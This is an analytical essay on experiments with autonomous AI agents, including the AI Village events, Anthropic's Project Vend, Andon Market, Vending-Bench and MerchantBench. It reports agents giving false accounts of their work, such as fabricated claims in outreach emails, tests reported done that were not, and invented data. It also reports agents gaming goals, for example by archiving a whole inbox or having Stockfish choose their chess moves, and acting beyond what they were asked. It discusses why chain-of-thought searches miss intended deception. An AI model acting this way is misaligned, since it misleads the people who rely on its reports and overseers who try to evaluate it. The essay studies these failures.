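The 2025 charity drive fits Tekofsky's claim fairly well, since 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that reached donors. But a group could end up no better than one of its members in two ways, and the claim is compatible with either. The other members may contribute almost nothing, or they may help a good deal and then waste the gains on things like the contact list.

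If she is right, the group is also very inefficient. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams of models owe most of their apparent advantage to using more computing power, with some important exceptions. Four agents in the Village use roughly four times as much computing power as one, so they should do better than a lone agent rather than just match it.

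Tekofsky suspects that the strongest agents might do better alone, because weaker ones derail them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports of broken websites led other agents to doubt their own computers. o3 did more damage, spending the first days of the merchandise contest giving its rivals technical support that was mostly hallucinated. It opened a store only after the staff reminded it of the goal. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* lists things o3 made up, including a phone and some merchandise sales as well as the budget and the contact list.

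After months of this, the staff removed o3 from the Village. This makes the agents' later progress harder to interpret, because later teams had better models and also no longer had o3. Some of the improvement in how the agents worked together may therefore be due to o3's removal rather than to better models.

### Agreeing too quickly

The agents rarely argue about a plan. Kozobarich describes a session where they had a new tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world. Opus 4 suggested a work of art big enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt, which people might have played. The agents then praised each other's ideas as "brilliant" and added to them. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and o3 had made a flowchart.

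Agents that agree with one another can also settle on too modest a plan. In 2026 the staff asked five agents to train a model to lead them. Tekofsky's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.5 proposed something like a tool for delegating tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a model so small that it could hardly have used the Village's software. Kimi K2.6 encouraged them. The staff had to ask the agents to use a more capable model.

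In both cases the agents followed the first proposal, and nobody questioned it. This saves time when the proposal is good, as it was at the start of the agents' second public event.

### The June 2026 event

On Monday 8 June 2026 the staff asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to organise an event at a venue in San Francisco. The agents had a budget of $1,000 and a week of Larissa Schiavo's time. Schiavo, who had read *Resonance* aloud in the park a year earlier, would spend the money at their request and could push back on their ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that also had an agent in the Village that week, wrote AI Digest's history of the event.

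GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase of the Village's work. The agents had merged the two proposals before Schiavo greeted them. She offered them two venues, they unanimously chose The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon they had a paid venue, a date and a sign-up page.

The agents then settled into different jobs. GPT-5.5 wrote most of the planning documents, including the evening's schedule, the food plan and a ranked list of journalists. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the mistake got onto the flyers, and it later ran the rehearsal. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked after the Artifact Wall, a web page where guests could post short pieces of writing.

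Claude Fable 5 joined on the Tuesday and immediately tested the materials by going through them as "Sam", a shy guest with no technical knowledge who wouldn't ask for help. One activity left Sam stuck with no fallback, the schedule sign showed old times, and a web page was broken. Fable 5 ranked the problems by severity, and the agents fixed all of them that day. Because Fable 5 had taken no part in writing the materials, it was more likely to notice what a guest wouldn't understand than the other agents, who already knew what each sign was supposed to mean. Fable 5 also built the Artifact Wall, which Schiavo had suggested, and caught two errors shortly before the print deadline.

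The agents also got in each other's way. By Tuesday they had so many overlapping documents that Schiavo asked them to remove the duplication, and they cut down to one main file. On Saturday she asked for a one-page guide for two friends who would be helping. Opus 4.8 wrote it within minutes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced that it had written one too. Agents duplicated work like this several times that day. Two agents that read the same request at the same moment will both start on it unless one claims it first. The agents did claim jobs when they divided up Fable 5's work, after the staff told them that Anthropic had suspended the model.

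Half an hour before the doors opened, Gemini 3.5 Flash cleared the test messages off the Artifact Wall. Opus 4.8 noticed two remaining spam messages, but Gemini 3.5 Flash had already paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working on a different goal in the other chat room, had been following the event through the history search. It found the moderation key in a project file and hid the spam. This was the week's best unplanned help, but it also showed that an agent outside the team could change what guests saw without asking anyone.

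### On the night

Schiavo started the welcome at 7:30pm. Each of the four agents had one line. GPT-5.5 had to remind Opus 4.8 of the opening line while Opus was consolidating its memory. The agents also left out the command that turned their text into speech, so they had to repeat their lines after a helper pointed this out. Schiavo called Kimi K2.6 twice before it gave the last line.

In the next segment, the agents were to take turns answering a question. GPT-5.5 answered before Opus 4.8 could introduce the format, but the segment then went well until Kimi's turn, when Kimi said nothing. Schiavo prompted it twice, then suggested improvising, and Opus 4.8 covered for it. Kimi later explained that it had been consolidating its memory.

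The agents had rehearsed this sequence on Thursday in under two and a half minutes, with no collisions. But Opus 4.8 had called that rehearsal because all the agents were awake. It tested whether they knew the order, not whether they could cope if one of them wasn't awake, which was the most likely cause of trouble on the night.

The chance that at least one of four agents will miss its cue in a four-line sequence is about 29%. This rough estimate assumes that the agents consolidate independently, every 14 minutes (Gemini 3.1 Pro's average pace) and for 69 seconds each time (as Opus 4.8 did), which makes each agent unavailable about 8.2% of the time. Kimi later proposed never consolidating during a live segment to prevent missed cues.

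Fifteen people came, although more than 70 had signed up. One of them, Toshi, held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash said a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. All three were wrong, but they did better than the agents of 2025 in one respect, because they didn't adopt the first answer. A listener who hears three different answers can tell that the agents can't see properly. If all three had said it was a knife, nobody relying on them would have had any reason to doubt it.

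### What the organiser contributed

The second event was much better organised than the first, but the agents had far more help.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Help from Schiavo or the staff in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | A park, after 26 days | The Fold, on the first afternoon | Schiavo found two venues and signed for one |
| Money | None | $1,000 | The staff supplied it and Schiavo spent it |
| Documents | Story draft scattered over several files | One main planning file | Schiavo asked the agents to remove duplicates |
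| Faults found before the event | Mostly by viewers | Mostly by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | Schiavo tested the equipment at the venue |
| Live segments | Slides repaired during the reading | Late and missed cues | Schiavo gave the cues and filled the gaps |
| Sign-ups | 8 known two days before | More than 70 | AI Digest's newsletter went out on the first night |
| Attendance | 23 to 25 | 15 | |

The speed with which the agents got a venue is little evidence of their ability, because an experienced organiser gave them a choice of two and they had the money to pay for one. Schiavo also bought the supplies and handled the printing, neither of which any of the agents could have done. When her own printer broke, she used FedEx.

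She also improved some of their decisions. For example, the agents had ruled out QR codes on printed materials, but they reversed this within an hour when she objected. Viewers gave this kind of advice in 2025 too, but it was mixed in with requests for cat pictures, and o3 often said the opposite.

The agents' improvement is clearest in how they checked their work. In 2025 they shared broken links and searched for a list that didn't exist, and people usually had to point out the mistakes. In 2026 they caught a wrong address and several faults in their own materials, and AI Digest's history mentions no false belief that delayed the whole team. Fable 5, a capable new agent, deserves much of the credit, so the improvement may be due more to its arrival than to better teamwork.

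Fewer people came than in 2025, even though the event was better organised. About one in five of those who signed up attended. Sign-ups had reached 37 after AI Digest's newsletter went out, so the agents were again relying heavily on people who already followed the project.

The agents in the other chat room had neither an organiser nor guests to prepare for. The comparison is loose, because their goal that week was "Surprise each other!" and most were older or smaller models. When Claude Opus 4.5 stopped publishing its numbered fragments of writing for several hours, the others decided that the silence was deliberate. By the end of the event they had a gallery of 253 web pages, many about a party that none of the agents was attending. DeepSeek-V3.2 posted monitoring updates about every two minutes. After an automatic message prompted it to do something productive, it paused for eight minutes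 and then resumed the updates.

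## Whether the agents' reports of progress can be trusted

An agent that wrongly records a job as finished will leave it undone, even if it was willing to continue, and an observer who relies on that record will overrate the agent. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky recounts that during the merchandise contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and had Instagram and Google landing pages for its store. A fan then wrote to tell it that none of this had happened. Anyone who believed the report would have concluded that the agent had tried to promote its store without success.

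### The search for stated intent

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out what to say or do. Some companies keep the full text private and release only a shorter version, called a chain-of-thought summary.

For the review of 2025, Tekofsky and her colleagues searched 109,000 of these summaries for signs of intentional deception. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

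Such cases are easy to miss. In November 2025, less than three months before the review came out, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and hadn't noticed any such cases. At that time, she informally compared the agents' emails and claims with what had happened, then looked in their chains of thought and memories for an explanation. She doesn't explain how the staff did the later search, so it is unclear whether people or a language model read the summaries, or what counted as an intention.

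The 64 cases are not an estimate of how often the agents made false claims. To be among them, a fabrication had to meet four conditions:

- the agent knew that the claim was false;
- it wrote down its intention;
- the summary kept that statement;
- the staff's search found it.

Suppose that agents write down half of their intended fabrications, that summaries keep 80% of those statements, and that the search finds 80% of the ones that remain. The 64 cases would then imply 64 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 200 intended fabrications. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones in the Village.

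Other studies provide some evidence that models often leave things out of their chains of thought. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) put hints into questions and checked whether models mentioned them. Over more than 9,000 test cases, the models systematically under-reported what had influenced them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when the prompt is realistic and not deliberately biased. Neither study involved agents planning to deceive anyone, but both give reason not to treat an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof of honesty.

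Even the figure of 200 would leave out every false claim that an agent believed, or made without thinking about whether it was true. In the Village, such claims seem to have been much more common.

### Placeholders that turn into facts

OpenAI's o3 often filled gaps with made-up data and later treated the data as real. The staff gave it an empty memory file and asked it to make a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up username and password. This does no harm until memory consolidation drops the fact that the details are invented, and the agent starts to treat the account as real. The false contact list may have started in a similar way.

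Tekofsky found that none of the other models shared o3's habit, though she gives no counts. In another test, agents with fresh memories had to create a personal website, and o3 invented a person called Alex Doe as the subject of its site. It did this without its months of accumulated notes, so the habit probably came from the model and not from one agent's history in the Village.

### Work that the agents hadn't done

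In the summer of 2025, the staff asked the agents to design their own benchmark and test themselves on it. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them. It rushed through the list, writing descriptions of documents instead of the documents themselves and building interfaces that did nothing when used. It started to test one of these interfaces, gave up, and reported success, listing features the program didn't have. Anyone who measured persistence by the number of tasks agents reported completing would have ranked Opus 4 above an agent that had done ten tests properly.

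3.7 Sonnet also claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. It was more accurate in the games contest, where it recognised that it was making no progress. The constant feedback in a game may help an agent report its progress accurately, but Opus 4.1 said it was winning at Mahjong when it hadn't matched any tiles.

Some false claims may come from confusion about which agent did the work. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's account of a day in the Village, notes that the Claude agents seemed bad at telling each other apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post saying it was new to the Village, which it wasn't, apparently copying Opus 4.5's introduction. An agent that reads in its prompt that "Claude" sent an email could mistakenly take credit for it.

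Agents outside the Village make similar claims. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents, includes a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to make the fix appear to work. These incidents, too, show only that such behavior occurs, not how often.

### The 300 emails

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents (3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

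The first batch was part of the goal to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 had built a tool for checking which benefits a person is eligible for, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, turning down Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it.

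The agents then exaggerated the claim further. Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3 had tested it. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had understood its own rejection, eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, so forgetting can't explain what it wrote. Tekofsky thinks it most likely held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

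In the second batch of emails, the agents promoted a daily puzzle game, and a misread rejection can't explain their false claims. Sonnet 4.5 began by falsely telling a YouTube channel that it had followed the channel for years. The other agents were mostly accurate for the first five to ten emails and then started inventing things. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game in class, and 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers and testimonials from teachers. In its chain of thought, the only reason 3.7 Sonnet gave for the numbers was to "demonstrate relevance".

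More than half of 300 emails is more than 150, over twice the 64 cases from the review. But Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate when she looked through the Claude agents' chains of thought in November. A search for stated intentions would therefore miss many of the false claims that matter most to the people who receive them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively calls it the most honest agent in the Village so far. GPT-5 also sent seven, some of which contained the same kinds of false claims as the Claude agents' emails. But most of the Claude agents were still accurate at that stage in their emails about the puzzle game, so Gemini may have stopped before it would have started making false claims.

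The emails also complicate AI Digest's claim that the agents became more truthful during 2025. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were among the newest agents at the time, and Sonnet 4.5 started the story about Heifer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of long real-world tests, reports meaningful improvement in the late-2025 agents but still lists "persistent hallucination" among the Village's limitations. The newer agents may have invented fewer phones and budgets but made more false claims to strangers, partly because they wrote to many more strangers.

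The Claude agents stuck to their goals throughout and kept sending emails although almost nobody replied. Persistence is not good in itself, since agents at AI companies exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, including in an incident that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*.

### Meeting the letter of a goal

An agent's report can also be true but misleading. Tekofsky writes that Gemini 3 Pro met a goal of an empty inbox by archiving every email at once. The inbox was empty, but archiving emails doesn't answer them.

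The only checkmates in the December 2025 chess tournament came from agents that let Stockfish, a free chess program that plays far better than any human, choose their moves. The winner, DeepSeek-V3.2, was one of these agents. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* notes that Lichess, the site where they played, forbids "computer-assisted players". The agents noticed the ban when they registered, and Binksmith had to clarify how it applied to players that are computers.

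Using Stockfish was resourceful if the goal was to win, but if the goal was to find out how well the models play chess, the checkmates provide almost no evidence. The instruction to "compete" could mean either, though given the site's rule, the agents should have asked. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a less ambiguous case, in which agents in a hacking challenge simply marked tasks as completed.

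### Thirty-nine participants and no experiment

In September 2025, the staff asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with 18 conditions, which combined two factors with three levels each and one with two. Each condition had five scenarios, so the agents needed 90 versions of the material. Opus 4.1 calculated that they also needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

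After four days of planning, the agents hadn't produced any of this material. Zak told them to focus on what they could do with a computer and start running the experiment. Opus 4.1 built a survey and tested it on itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7 Sonnet. It then computed statistics from the three responses and concluded that the sample was biased, because all the participants were young and preferred not to state their gender.

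The agents also made promises to participants that they couldn't keep. GPT-5 wrote a survey that falsely offered payment and cited an ethics review board, but never shared it. Others promised confidentiality, although the Village is public. Tekofsky says in *Research Robots* that the staff sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading people. The staff also reminded them that they could recruit by email and Twitter, which were their most effective methods.

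By the end of the two weeks, 39 people had taken part. When Opus 4.1 exported the data, it found that participants had never been assigned to experimental conditions. The agents had planned to assign them by the last digit of their birth year, which the survey asked for, but nobody had built the step that did so, and everyone had answered the same questions. Tekofsky's later review says the study lacked a control condition, but it had no different conditions to compare at all. Even if the assignment had worked, each of the 18 groups would have had only about two people.

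The agents were fairly honest about this mistake. Opus 4.1 recorded it as unrecoverable, and Gemini wrote a final report criticising every error in the study. But a reader who sees only the participant count could be misled. The agents persisted through CAPTCHAs and suspended accounts to recruit 39 strangers, but by then they had lost track of why they needed participants. A three-person trial could have revealed the problem if Opus 4.1 had checked whether the three answers came from different conditions.

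### Restrictions on contacting people

After the email campaigns, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. In December 2025 the staff gave the agents a goal of performing acts of kindness, and some recipients of unsolicited thank-you emails regarded them as spam. Tekofsky lists this among the events that led the staff to tighten the agents' guidance.

In 2026 the staff added the approval tool that the agents used during that year's charity drive. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for humans, it has to submit the text and say who will receive it. According to Binksmith, the staff approve a request only if they expect the message to provide substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who write to them first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

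This changed what the agents could do to reach their goals. In the charity drive, it helped push them towards appealing to other AI agents. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) describes a research goal that the staff set in May 2026. The agents in the #best room studied how AI models judge their own work, so they didn't need to recruit anyone. They may have picked that topic anyway, but AI models were easier to recruit than people.

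The restrictions also make it harder to tell whether agents have become more truthful. If agents send fewer emails to strangers, they will send fewer false ones even if their honesty hasn't changed. The rejected requests would be better evidence, because they show what an agent would have sent. The approval requirement doesn't cover what agents write in their own memories or tell each other in the chat, which is where the false story about Heifer started.

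### What outsiders can check

In June 2025, viewers voted on whether o3 should keep leading the team organising the *Resonance* event. o3 announced that it had won without looking at the result. 3.7 Sonnet checked the poll and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position. Another agent could correct o3's claim because the poll was a record that o3 hadn't written.

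Many of the Village's results have a record of this kind, though it usually confirms less than the claim suggests.

| Claim | Record outside the agent's account | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | The donation site's total | Whose work brought in the money |
| Products sold | Printful's orders | Whether the buyers were already fans of the Village |
| Newsletter subscribers | Substack's count | Whether they read the newsletter |
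| People surveyed | Typeform's responses | Whether the survey tested anything |
| Chess games won | The moves stored by Lichess | Who or what chose the moves |
| A charity's endorsement | The charity's own reply | Very little, if the reply is clear |
| Tests completed | Screenshots and saved files | Whether the tests were any good |
| Poverty reduced | None | Nearly everything |

Opus 4.5 had the most successful newsletter, which gained 98 subscribers in a week. That number is easy to verify, but it is unclear how many of the subscribers the agent won over by itself, because Village viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers.

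No outside record shows what an agent intended, so anyone who repeated AI Digest's search of the chain-of-thought summaries would still depend on what the agents had written about themselves. It would be easier to measure how often the agents' claims are false, whatever they intended. Binksmith's June 2026 list of questions for outside researchers included which agents over-report success the most. Researchers could start with claims that can be checked against an email, a survey response or a saved file, and count how many are true.

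## Longer-running shops and repeatable simulations

Shops make an agent's claims easier to check because the cash balance is a running score that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Researchers can also simulate a shop and restart it from the first day as often as their budget allows. Most Village goals offer neither advantage, so it is often unclear whether an episode there reflects a common weakness or bad luck in one run.

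### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office for a month, according to The Decoder. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, partnered with Anthropic on the project and restocked the shop. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did most of the Village's fundraising that April.

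In his blog post *Project Vend*, Willison quotes Claudius's instructions, which told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the office chat system. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

Claudius lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, though this was a single run with no human shopkeeper for comparison. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. It lost the most by buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

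Claudius also had trouble sticking to a correction. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Unlike many of the Village's agents, which didn't notice their mistakes, Claudius had accepted the correction and chosen a sensible remedy.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning it was claiming to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and recorded a meeting, which never happened, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had modified it as a joke. Claudius went back to running the shop, as a persistent agent should after a setback, but it had replaced one false belief with another. Anthropic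 doesn't know why the episode began or how Claudius recovered.

### What made the shop profitable

The shop did much better later in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, says that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius also had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. But Anthropic had changed almost everything at once:

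- **Model:** Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **Tools:** Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a stock list that always showed what it had paid.
- **Procedures:** its instructions now told it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either.
- **Roles:** an agent called Seymour Cash became its chief executive, and another, Clothius, took over custom merchandise.

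Anthropic counts the procedures among the most useful changes. This is plausible because they addressed a known fault, Claudius's habit of quoting low prices without research. Afterwards, its prices went up and the delivery times it quoted became longer and more realistic.

The chief executive agent, Cash, probably didn't help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. One of its messages understated how far the shop was from its quarterly target by about $64. At night the two agents sometimes drifted into exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

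Clothius was more useful, since it had its own job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

Nobody tested the new model and the new tools separately, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from each. Customers had also begun to tire of talking Claudius into bad deals, which would have raised profits even with the old model and tools.

### A shop with rent to pay

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude. Luna's goal was to make a profit. According to Fortune (2026), each of Andon Labs' shops and cafés has a lead agent that gives other agents tasks such as buying stock, while people do the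 physical work.

Luna hired staff and found painters for the shop, but the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that it also made some odd purchases. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that the candle orders were a repeated problem, and that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier even though the shop doesn't sell tea.

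The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna estimated that the shop needed to bring in about $500 a day to break even. That looks optimistic, since rent alone is about $250 a day, which leaves the same amount for stock, wages and everything else.

According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They seem to have been right. In mid-September, about five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report from the news site SFGate under a headline saying the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

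The clearest evidence about Luna's persistence is a staffing decision. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna had given repeated warnings, and that people reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. Luna had kept responding to individual late arrivals without applying its own policy.

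Andon Market can't show how Luna compares with a human manager, because there was no similar shop run by a person. A person might also have lost money in the first five months. The founders told KTVU that they would switch to better models as companies released them, so if the shop becomes profitable, the profit will be as hard to explain as Claudius's improvement.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote Andon Labs. The founders say they want to learn what agents can handle, not to earn retail margins. Either purpose gives Andon Labs a reason to keep the shop open that an ordinary owner wouldn't have, so its survival is weak evidence of how well Luna runs it.

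### The same vending machine, five times

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs' founders built a simulated business that they could restart. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed suppliers, ordered products, set prices and told a second agent to fill the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated customers' purchases based on price, weather and the day of the week.

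A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score was its net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs. One person with no knowledge of the task also tried it once, for five hours.

| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
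| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

All of these models are now old, so their scores matter less than the spread between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, more than twice o3-mini's, but it sold nothing in its worst run. It made money in three of its five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. If those were the true odds, somebody who ran each model once would have a 32% chance of seeing o3-mini make money and Sonnet lose money, and only a 12% chance of seeing the opposite.

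### One misread email

Many of the worst runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email would give an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent would assume the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. The agent would tell its helper to fill the machine, and the helper would report an error. The agent could have recovered by checking again that afternoon.

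In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to respond. o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem, and later spent about 1,300 messages writing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

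Gemini 2.5 Pro did something similar in the Village when it blamed its misclicks on websites and later on a hostile intelligence. Vending-Bench makes it much less likely that this was peculiar to Gemini or its accumulated memories. Fresh copies of models from several companies also responded to a minor obstacle by forming a theory about why they couldn't continue, then acted on the theory without testing it.

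Agents could recover, but rarely did. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, at one point offering to search for cat videos. It then reread an old email and inferred from its date that the products had arrived after it tried to stock them. It filled the machine and made some sales.

### Whether a full memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson doubt that the agents broke down because they ran out of room in their context. In most of their runs, an agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). Sonnet reached this limit on day 51 on average but kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before it reached the limit on day 32.

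Backlund and Petersson also compared nine models and found almost no correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This evidence is weakened by its dependence on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation in their published averages rises to 0.81.

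Even a high correlation wouldn't show that full memories cause breakdowns, because a model that does less each day takes longer to fill its memory and also spreads its 2,000 messages over more days. The individual failures are better evidence, since a misread delivery date can ruin a run in the first weeks. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

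Vending-Bench therefore supports the narrow claim that agents can break down without running out of context. It is much weaker evidence about memory consolidation in the Village, because the Vending-Bench agents could keep unlimited notes and never had to rewrite them.

### A year of selling online

Andon Labs released a successor, Vending-Bench 2, later in 2025. Other researchers have since built more demanding businesses and tested newer models in them. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop that runs for a year. Its catalogue holds 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba, and customer demand follows a year of real orders.

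The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products. It gets a turn every 12 simulated hours for a year, 730 in all, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. When a customer orders something, the shop pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews may come even later, so the agent has to connect them to an earlier choice.

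Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two scaffolds, running each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct is a minimal scaffold, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory and running code. They compared the models with three people who had no experience selling online and with a simple program that followed fixed rules. The program checked the shop daily, removed products that weren't selling or had supply problems, and replaced them with products from a market report.

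The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of turns in which the operator did anything during its least active 30-day period.

| Operator | Scaffold | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Active turns in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 217.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | 59.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | 52.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | 40.9 | 99% |
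| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hermes | 35.6 | 32% |
| Fixed rules | None | 24.5 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Hermes | 24.0 | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | 20.7 | 11% |

The best combination earned 27% as much as the people did on average. The fixed-rule program beat six of the 16 combinations, although it could not learn from its results. Three people are a small sample, but one unusually good shopkeeper would not easily explain such a large gap.

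The researchers also changed the scaffold while keeping the model the same, a comparison that Project Vend lacked. Seven of the eight models did better with Hermes, and average assets were 53% higher. The results ranged from a 188% gain for Qwen3.7-Max to a 4% loss for Kimi K2.6. Qwen's figure is very uncertain, since its three Hermes runs had a standard deviation of 55% of their average. In the Village, by contrast, the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much the same in different scaffolds. How much a scaffold matters seems to depend on the model and the job.

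### Slowing down and giving up

Several models did less as the year went on. With Hermes, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 62% of its turns in the first quarter and 37% in the last. With ReAct, that share fell from 68% to 23%, while supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of its actions. An agent that does this still appears to be looking after its shop but has mostly stopped looking for better products or changing its prices. GPT-5.4 had a similar habit of searching the Village's chat history.

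Activity didn't decline in every case. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active almost all year with ReAct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 70% to 87% of its turns with Hermes. But activity wasn't enough to succeed. The fixed rules produced an action every turn, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less when it was nearly always active than when it had better tools and acted less often.

In one Kimi K2.6 run, the agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, though it still had ways to improve the shop's results, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Kimi K2.6 had also stopped to wait during the Village's 2026 charity drive while other agents kept posting. Together, the two episodes make it less likely that either was a fluke, but they don't show how often Kimi gives up.

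Some agents kept working but acted on a false belief. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in this simulation has its own demand, so the theory was wrong, but Opus cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the length of the year and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. It realised its mistake only after the supposed last day had passed.

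Both scaffolds had the agent summarise its history when it grew too long, much as the Village does. These two cases therefore give some support to the idea that an error in an agent's memory can become a lasting policy. However, the researchers picked both examples from the logs, and they measured only the decline in activity for every combination.

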